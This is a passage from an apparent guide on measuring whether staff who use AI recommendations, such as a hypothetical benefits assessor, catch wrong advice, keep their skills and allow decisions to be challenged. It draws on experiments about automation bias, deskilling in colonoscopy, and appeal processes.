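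Planted errors take a long time to accumulate. If one file in 50 has a planted error, Lind would see eight in a quarter. If she caught four, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, so the office should not use the result to judge her personally. Ten assessors together would see 80 in a quarter. If a team catches 30 of 60 planted errors, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 38% to 62%. The uncertainty is greater if a few assessors made most of the catches, because the 60 results are then not independent.

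The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the team missed. Suppose the team caught half of the planted errors and corrected 40 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 80 real errors, and the team missed about 40 of them. Using the interval of 38% to 62% for the catch rate, the estimate of missed errors ranges from about 25 to 65. If the planted errors were easier to spot, these estimates are too low.

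### What to compare the catch rate with

Someone who catches only half of the errors may still have sound judgment. If an adviser is right 96% of the time and a full check takes an hour, Lind would spend 25 hours on average to find one error. An office that allows her 20 minutes a file has already decided against full checks, so it can be rational for her to accept an occasional error.

The most useful comparison is with similar assessors who decide the same 60 files without a recommendation. If they get only 31 right, the files are hard and the advice has done little damage, but if they get 54 right, the advice has stopped people from using knowledge they would otherwise have used. The office can also compare the team with its own results from two years earlier, using errors of similar difficulty. Or it can check whether the file contained the evidence needed to catch the error. Lind could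 have caught it if the consultant's letter was in the file and she never opened it, but nobody could have caught it from the file if the letter never reached the office.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, made the first of these comparisons with people whose work resembles Lind's. They gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules for food assistance. A control group of 31 saw no advice. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions, up to 21 of which the researchers had made incorrect. On easy questions, caseworkers without advice were right 75% of the time, but those who saw a wrong suggestion were right about 30% of the time. The control group shows that most caseworkers could have answered these easy questions correctly, although the result rests on only four questions.

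The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, they answered only 76% of the questions correctly. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). A general warning to trust the chatbot less might therefore have made their answers worse. Caseworkers without advice averaged 49%, so someone who blindly followed even the worst chatbot, which was 53% accurate, could expect to do slightly better. A caseworker could have had good reason to follow the chatbot in general and still have failed to use what she knew on an easy question.

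### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Noticing wrong advice sometimes means recognising that nobody has a good answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the experiments' AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

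In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
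|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when unpaid participants had access to AI. In the fourth experiment the advice appeared automatically, and the results were much the same as when people had to ask for it.

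Payment helped only a little. In the third experiment, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Because a wrong answer lost as much money as a right answer earned, participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than half sure they were right. Yet paid participants who could use the AI answered at least 92% of the questions and got no more than 17% right.

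Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had chosen questions that the model would get wrong. Stronger models that the researchers tested often got all but the hardest question right. Someone who had never noticed the colour of the uniform had some reason to trust an AI's answer.

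The fall in accuracy is better evidence of lost judgment, because some people gave up answers they would have got right alone. The effect of payment is also evidence of this. People cannot learn the colour of a uniform by being paid ten cents, so some who saw the advice must have been able to do better than they did without payment. The experiments did not test whether "I don't know" would become as rare when the advice is usually right, as it is in most offices.

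### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments on a total of 1,372 people, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think it costs ten. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

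In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates how gullible people were. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, and those without the chatbot failed on more than half of the puzzles. The 14.3-point drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. Participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If an unopened chat made no difference, accuracy fell by an average of about 27 points when people opened it (14.3 / 0.528). So, on balance, about one in four consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one.

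Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. People averaged 45.8% accuracy without a chatbot. With one, they averaged 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. It was wrong about half the time, so access to it raised average accuracy to about 51%. Shaw and Nave also counted following a wrong answer as surrender without observing how carefully people thought, so someone who worked through a puzzle and made the same mistake as the chatbot would count too.

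In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for other participants. They also followed its right answers more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

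Deadlines had the opposite effect. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it and found the right answer 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the time limit. If an office finds that its staff rarely catch wrong advice, it should therefore check how many files they have to decide in a day before blaming their judgment.

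### Trained staff and public officials

Many experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, use people with no training or stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. When studies did find bias among experts doing their own kind of task, the evidence was much weaker. Gosciak and colleagues' results with caseworkers are a reason not to rely on expertise alone, but the caseworkers were taking a test with no client waiting for the answer, and they said that only about half of the questions reflected their daily work.

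*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice and could then change their answer. When an AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the others about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and performance in practice rounds. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may their choice of a military career or the fact that the other group took the test three years earlier.

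Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes trials where the person's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easy rounds and got AI advice in about four ninths of them, which should give about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The percentages for cadets are based on 516, so the researchers could have excluded very few rounds where the cadet already agreed with the advice. The correct-switch rate avoids this problem because it leaves such rounds out.

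The evidence on public officials is mixed. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports three experiments about decisions on teachers' jobs in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, which here means following an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. But officials who believed every adviser equally would produce the same result, so it does not show that officials catch wrong advice.

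PsyPost describes another experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers graded work that carried a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a colleague. Comparing the two labels shows whether people treat an AI differently from a person. A tester also needs a group of teachers who see no score, to measure how much harm the wrong score does.

### Rare errors and announced tests

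Errors are harder to catch when a system makes fewer of them. Suppose a file strikes Lind as odd in 60% of the cases where the recommendation is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. If one recommendation in five is wrong, then when a file looks odd, the recommendation is wrong 75% of the time. If only one in 50 is wrong, that falls to about 20%, and overriding the recommendation just because the file looks odd would usually be a mistake. Lind should still look further, but after enough false alarms she may stop doing so.

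Experiments support this reasoning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A tester who plants errors in one file out of five will get results sooner, but may therefore make the staff more alert than usual. Even a low rate of planted errors has some effect. If the system already makes 16 errors in 400 files, planting eight more raises the share of wrong advice from 4% to 6%.

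Staff who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual. Keeping it secret would avoid this, but it would deceive people about their own work, and they may lose trust in the system and their managers when they find out. A reasonable compromise is to announce that planted errors will appear during the year, without saying when or in which files. The office can then compare how often staff override the AI's advice before and after the announcement. If the rate rises from 3% to 6% before the office plants any errors, the announcement has probably changed behaviour, and the catch rate will overstate how alert people normally are.

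Public controversy may have a similar effect. In the second Dutch experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern, but they took part shortly after a scandal over public authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made them unusually careful. An office that tests its staff just after a publicised failure should therefore repeat the test later.

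### Remedies that also work as tests

Some measures that help people catch errors also produce evidence about their judgment. The most informative is having people record their own judgment before they see the advice. If Lind accepts a planted refusal, reviewers can then tell whether she had the right answer and gave it up or had already missed the evidence. This step is less certain to help her catch errors, since Fogliato's experiment had mixed results.

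An office can also add a button for "the file does not settle this" and count how often people use it. To test assessors, it can remove a necessary document from a closed file and attach a confident recommendation. Assessors should ask for the document. If they ask for it when they see no recommendation but not when they see one, the advice has had the same effect as in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. IBM Think points out that those experiments tested no safeguards, so it is unknown whether such a button would help.

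Immediate feedback has better support as a remedy, because Shaw and Nave's participants improved when it was combined with payment. Telling assessors about each planted error as soon as they decide a file would turn the test into training. The catch rate would then measure how well they respond to training, so the office should first complete one round without feedback.

Sometimes people let wrong advice through because the software makes it laborious to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If Lind can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a page to reject it, her office could shorten the rejection form for a random half of the files. A higher catch rate in that half would show that assessors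 had been noticing errors and letting them pass.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend requiring more effort before a person accepts advice. They discuss "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider their reasoning, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a recommendation. An office could test either by using it in a random half of the planted files and a random half of the ordinary ones, then comparing how often people catch wrong advice and how often they reject good advice, with and without it.

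### Why self-reported confidence is weak evidence

Asking staff whether they still trust their own judgment would take much less effort than planting errors. In a 2026 survey of 1,923 working adults in the United States and Canada, six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking", and participants reported less confidence in their own reasoning, according to The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026). The American Psychological Association, which published the study, described the findings as a correlation. People may have lost confidence because they relied on AI, or relied on AI because they already doubted themselves. AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance On GenAI Is Linked To Lower Confidence* reports that the researchers recruited through professional networks, online forums and LinkedIn, so the six-in-ten figure may not hold for workers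 in general.

Even a survey without these problems would measure what people believe about their ability, which can be very different from their actual ability. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants became far more confident in their answers as their accuracy fell. This is consistent with the survey, because people can feel sure of an answer the AI just gave them and still doubt they could have found it alone. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when a chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who rated their own familiarity higher were less accurate.

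In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each extra ten points of confidence in an answer went with 22% higher odds of that answer being right. But average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so the ratings would not have alerted a manager to the bad advice. If Lind reports that she trusts herself less than she used to, she may have lost some skill, or she may have learned how often she was wrong before the system arrived.

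## Testing what people can still do without the AI

To find out whether Lind has lost skill or only confidence, her office could switch the system off and check her decisions. Researchers use the term "deskilling" for the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. A single day without the AI would provide little evidence about deskilling. A full unassisted test measures how well people do their normal work with the AI off. It needs a baseline from before the AI arrived, randomly chosen AI-free periods afterwards, and a comparison group that never had the AI.

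Suppose that before Lind's office buys its system, experienced assessors recheck a sample of claims and find that the office decided 85% of them correctly. A year later, the software hides its recommendations on randomly chosen days, and on those days the office gets 79% right. In a similar office that never bought the system, accuracy fell from 85% to 83% over the same year.

- The baseline rules out the possibility that people were never any better. Without it, nobody could tell whether 79% was a decline.
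- The random choice of days rules out a difference in the work. If the office tested only during outages, or let assessors switch the system off when they liked, the AI-free files might be unusually hard or easy.
- The comparison group rules out causes that affect everybody, such as a new rule or harder claims. Those causes account for two of the six points here, which leaves four.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call the remaining four points the skilling effect:

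skilling effect = result after the AI is taken away − result for people who never had it

A manager who compares accuracy with the system on and off will overstate how much ability or effort the office has lost. If the office is right 95% of the time with the system on, its accuracy drops by 16 points on AI-free days. But 12 of those points are help from the system, which the office would also have lacked if it had never bought it. Only the other four points are a loss of ability or effort.

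Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered times. The staggered stops show whether people lose more of their ability to work without the AI the longer they use it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the advice.

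The two offices would each need about 2,750 checked claims before the system arrived, and as many afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point loss. Ten assessors who each decide 400 claims a quarter, with one AI-free day in ten, would take almost two years to decide that many without the AI. AI-free days could harm claimants, so the software should keep producing recommendations on those days without showing them to the assessors. A reviewer can then look at any file where the assessor and the software disagreed before the letter goes out.

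### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The most disputed evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that may turn into cancer).

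Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial that used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI's introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

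The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The study had a baseline and AI-free days, but no doctors who went without AI throughout, so a change in the patients could have affected the result. The patients did change. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres could take more people from the waiting list for other examinations. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients examined without AI in the later period were younger than those in the earlier one (a median of 59 years, against 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex. But the adjustment for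 age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of all the patients were examined.

The detection rate with the AI on is also puzzling. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI added about eight points, so doctors who had kept their skill and saw similar patients might have reached 36%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have become less attentive even with help, or this AI may have added much less than usual. A comparison group of doctors who never had the AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

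*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other researchers' published objections to the study. One is that the study includes no withdrawal times (how long doctors spent looking as they drew the camera out), so nobody can tell whether they were rushing. Another is that two further measures did not fall significantly, which critics think is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This second objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a similar proportion to the main result, and the fall only narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these are so rare that the data are compatible with a fall of almost half.

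The centre with the highest baseline, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. Results often return to normal after an unusually good three months, so some of that drop was to be expected. This would not explain the drop across all four centres unless they all had an unusually good autumn by chance.

### Three years in Yokohama

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, that installed AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. The researchers excluded examinations by novices and matched patients from the two kinds of room on recorded characteristics, which left 4,712 examinations, half of them with AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

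The researchers tracked detection with a running total that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected and falls when they find them less often. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI was introduced (the "high detectors") improved even in the rooms without it. The other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that the same data also showed doctors finding significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths.

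In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama researchers confirmed the difference. The rate of invasive cancer was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, and the rate of high-grade adenomas was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. But they noted that the numbers were small and that the overall rate of advanced growths was similar (4.7% and 4.1%). The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. The researchers thought the likelier explanation was a difference between the patients that the matching had missed.

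The published percentages exaggerate the gap. According to the reply, there were 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which would be 1.3% and 0.7% of the 2,356 patients in each group. The higher published figure of 1.8% makes sense if the researchers divided by the number of growths found, which was probably smaller without AI. High-grade adenomas were almost equally common when counted by patient, at 79 without AI and 72 with it. The difference in cancers remains, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

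Neither explanation of the cancers implies deskilling, since doctors found more of them without the AI. But the researchers' defence casts doubt on the finding of no decline, which depends on comparing patients from 2021 and 2023. If matching failed to make the two groups of patients alike, the 2021 and 2023 patients may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. The dispute also shows that investigators should measure something close to the harm that matters, because a doctor could keep up a good detection rate by finding many tiny adenomas while missing a few dangerous ones.

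### Why the results differ, and a later trial

A third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

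| | Poland | Yokohama | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Work without AI | on some days, with AI on others | in some rooms, with AI in others | after removal of the AI |
| Length of study | six months | three years | over three years |
| Doctors who never had AI | none | none | none |
| Detection without AI | fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | no decline; high detectors improved | experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after; inexperienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

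Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland may have been a temporary effect of working with AI on other days, which disappears once doctors stop using it. That is plausible, but their trial is weak evidence for it. The experienced doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their result is also compatible with a fall of about five points, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

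The Yokohama study's length could partly explain why its results differ from the Polish study's. Pedersen and colleagues object that over three years, doctors may improve or decline for reasons unrelated to AI. If the high detectors would have gained five points without AI but gained only three with it, AI left them two points lower than they would have been, even though their results went up. The three months in the Polish study left less time for such changes, but also less time to recover from a poor start, since doctors might become careless on AI-free days at first and then adjust.

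Patient mix could also have contributed to the difference in results. The Polish centres took in a new group of patients just as the AI arrived, whereas at the Yokohama hospital the effect of such a change would average out over three years.

The effect of starting skill is harder to explain. In Poland, detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, while in Yokohama the doctors with the highest initial rates improved. The Polish doctors had decades of experience, so they had little left to learn from the AI's markings. Some of the Yokohama doctors may still have been learning, though the published summary does not include their years of practice.

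A large American study had the comparison group that all three lacked. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares veterans' hospitals randomly selected to receive AI with others that did not receive it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. Yuichi Mori, senior author of the Polish study, had wondered in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* whether AI looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in them had got worse at working without it. Such a decline can't explain the benefit in the American study, because doctors in the comparison hospitals did not have the devices. But the study did not measure how doctors with AI performed when it was off, and Dominitz and colleagues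 conclude that deskilling "remains undetermined".

The Polish result is a good reason for an office to test its staff without the AI, but it is not an estimate of how much skill they will lose.

### Less effort or less skill

People can do worse without an AI because they have stopped trying or because they no longer know how to do the task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured whether people solved problems and whether they gave up, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked with GPT-5, which already had the answers, in a sidebar, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems and faced no penalty for wrong answers.

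| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading, 168 people | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they decided whom to drop using a short test given before the AI was available. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

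The reading experiment used practice questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants who had used the AI on five questions then answered three more without it. Their rate of correct answers on those three was 13 percentage points lower than that of people who had worked alone throughout, and their skip rate was seven points higher. Even if they would have got all the extra skipped questions right, skipping would explain only about half of the gap. The rest may come from careless reading, or from the practice the other group had just had on five similar questions. Participants are unlikely to have lost their ability to read in 13 minutes.

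How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People who had the AI but ignored it did best, at 89%. They can't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so they were probably more motivated or more able to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

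Other immediate tests give mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the gains from AI carried over and nobody did worse after the AI was removed. Its follow-up questions covered the task participants had just finished, so they did not test whether people could handle a new one.

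Delayed tests come closer to measuring lasting effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by André Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a school trial in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse on the exam. They failed to acquire a skill, rather than losing one they already had. This problem matters most for an office's new recruits, who have no baseline of their own. The office can compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage of training.

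There is less evidence that people lose what they once knew. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that pilots' flying skills also fade in automated cockpits, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures.

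| Study | When people worked without the tool | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | minutes after losing it | an immediate drop, in effort or from missed practice |
| Budzyń and colleagues | on days between days with AI | a fall while AI use continues, from less effort or less skill |
| Okumura and colleagues | in AI-free rooms over three years | a long-run decline, if it outweighs ordinary improvement |
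| Pedersen and colleagues | in the months after removal | a lasting loss, but not a brief one |
| Barcaui | 45 days after studying | a lasting gap in learning |
| Rinta-Kahila's team | after more than ten years of use | a loss of knowledge, but not how fast it returns |

An office can distinguish a lack of effort from a loss of skill by giving some assessors a reason to try harder without teaching them anything. On an AI-free day, it could tell a random half of its assessors that a senior colleague will go through every decision with them. If that half gets 84% right and the other half 77%, against a baseline of 85%, most of the drop came from a lack of effort. If both halves get 77%, the assessors have probably lost skill.

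The office should also test people again later. Trattner recommends testing on new cases after, for example, 7 to 14 days, so that a temporary drop in performance has time to fade, and longer follow-ups for professionals who use a tool repeatedly. If assessors work without the AI in the meantime, an improvement may mean that they have relearned the job. That is still useful, because the office learns how long it would need to recover from losing the system.

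### Choosing which skills to test

No office can test everything its staff used to do, and some lost skills don't matter. The crew of a coastal ferry can safely forget how to find their position from the stars, because they have radar, charts and a view of the shore. But they do need to notice when the satellite display puts the ferry a mile from where it is. On an ocean crossing with no land in sight, the stars may be the only independent check, so the skill is worth keeping there.

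A rule for choosing follows from this. For each task that the AI has taken over, suppose that its output is wrong or missing tomorrow. The skill needs testing if serious harm would occur before anyone else could catch the mistake or do the work. For Lind's office, this gives different answers for different tasks:

- Calculating the weekly payment: a spreadsheet gives an independent answer in seconds, so assessors can forget how to do it by hand.
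- Judging from medical letters whether somebody can work: the assessor may be the only person who reads the file before a refusal goes out, so everyone who approves refusals needs this skill.
- Deciding a full day's claims without the system: if claimants can wait four weeks and outages last two days, nobody needs to keep up the old speed. If some emergency payments are due within a day, the office needs enough trained people to handle those.

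The test should match the reason for keeping the skill. If assessors need the skill to cover outages, the office should measure speed as well as accuracy, since an assessor who is right 85% of the time but takes three days over each file cannot keep the service running. If they need it to notice bad advice, an unassisted test gives only part of the evidence, because someone who decides well alone may still accept planted errors when the AI is on. People may also need one skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which children must master before algebra even though a calculator can do them. New assessors may likewise need to work through simple files before they can judge difficult ones.

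There is a good case for letting other skills go, because keeping them up takes time and practising them on real cases can do harm. If the system is right 96% of the time and Lind 85%, every 100 claims she decides alone for practice will produce about 11 extra errors, unless someone reviews her decisions. Practising on closed files avoids these errors but still takes time.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

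His example supports letting a skill go once there is another way to deal with the failure. It gives less support for letting the skill go before then, because for some of those years a patient with a complication still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way. A surgeon will also usually notice when something has gone wrong, whereas an assessor who can no longer interpret a medical letter may approve a wrongful refusal without knowing it. Before an office lets a skill go, it should therefore name the person or tool that will take over when the AI fails, and check that the replacement does not depend on the same AI.

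## Measuring whether decisions can still be challenged

If Lind's system wrongly recommends a refusal and she misses the mistake, the claimant is the next person who might catch it. Nearly every office offers some form of appeal, so an investigator learns little from finding that one exists. The investigator needs to know how many wrongly refused people get the decision reversed in time for the reversal to help them.

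### Five steps from refusal to reversal

A wrongly refused claimant normally has to get through five steps, and an office can measure each of them:

1. Learning that the office used AI advice. The investigator can phone a random sample of refused claimants and ask how they think the office reached its decision. Claimants who don't know about the system can still appeal, but they will not think to ask which documents it read. If an assessor consulted a chatbot and kept no record, even the office may not know.
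2. Getting usable reasons. "Insufficient functional limitation" gives a claimant nothing to correct. "We found no evidence that you cannot stand for ten minutes" prompts her to send the consultant's letter again. The investigator can take refusals known to be wrong, give the letters and the claimants' papers to welfare advisers, and count how many advisers find the mistake.
3. Being able to afford to object. An appeal may cost a fee, a day's wages or months without income. The office can send a random half of refused claimants a partly completed appeal form and the number of a free adviser. If 10% of that half appeal and only 2% of the others do, then about eight in every 100 people stayed silent because appealing was too hard, and not because they accepted the decision.
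4. Reaching a reviewer who judges afresh. In a random half of appeals, the office can hide the recommendation and the first decision from the reviewer. If reviewers reverse 40% of refusals in that half and 20% in the other, they have been deferring to what they saw.
5. Winning in time. The office should count how many successful claimants received their money before the rent was due. An average waiting time can look good while a minority wait far too long.

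Suppose the office wrongly refuses 100 people. Of these, 90 learn that it used AI, and 45 of the 90 get usable reasons. Nine of the 45 object, seven of the nine reach an independent reviewer who judges the case afresh, and five of the seven get their money in time. The office has then corrected 5% of its wrongful refusals. If all nine reached such a reviewer, that would rise to about 6%. If twice as many people objected, it would rise to about 10%, provided the later steps worked as well for them. These figures are only a rough guide to where help is most needed, because some people win without ever learning that AI was involved.

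### What it costs an official to disagree

Lind can also correct a wrong recommendation before any letter goes out, but only if her office allows it and makes it reasonably easy. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a right to override has to work in practice as well as on paper. He warns that people in highly automated jobs get worse at detecting errors, especially when questioning the system is more trouble than it seems to be worth.

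The investigator should compare how much time, written justification and how many signatures an official needs to agree with the AI's advice and to disagree with it, and how each choice affects her performance appraisal. A low override rate may reflect a laborious form more than trust in the system.

Advice can also be harder to override in one direction than the other. Suppose Lind needs a supervisor's signature to turn a recommended refusal into a grant, but not to turn a grant into a refusal. The system errs equally in both directions, recommending eight wrongful refusals and eight wrongful grants. She corrects six of the wrongful grants but only two of the wrongful refusals, because the signature takes days. The office ends the quarter with six wrongful refusals and two wrongful grants, so its procedure has added a bias toward refusal that the advice did not have.

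### Why appeal figures mislead

Suppose an office issues 10,000 refusals, people appeal 20 of them, and the office reverses 18. Neither 90% (18 of 20) nor 0.18% (18 of 10,000) is a reliable estimate of the share of refusals that were wrong, because the 20 people who appealed were not a random sample. They may have had unusually strong cases or a relative who knew the rules. The other 9,980 refusals include wrong ones that people were too ill to challenge, as well as correct ones that people accepted.

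A random re-review can fill this gap. Experts check randomly chosen decisions afresh, whether or not anyone appealed. Suppose they re-examine 400 of the refusals that nobody appealed and find 60 of them wrong, which is 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 19%. Across all 9,980 unappealed refusals, that implies about 1,500 wrongful ones, with an interval of about 1,200 to 1,900.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
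|---|---|---|
| Appeals that succeeded | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 18 of 10,000 | 0.18% |
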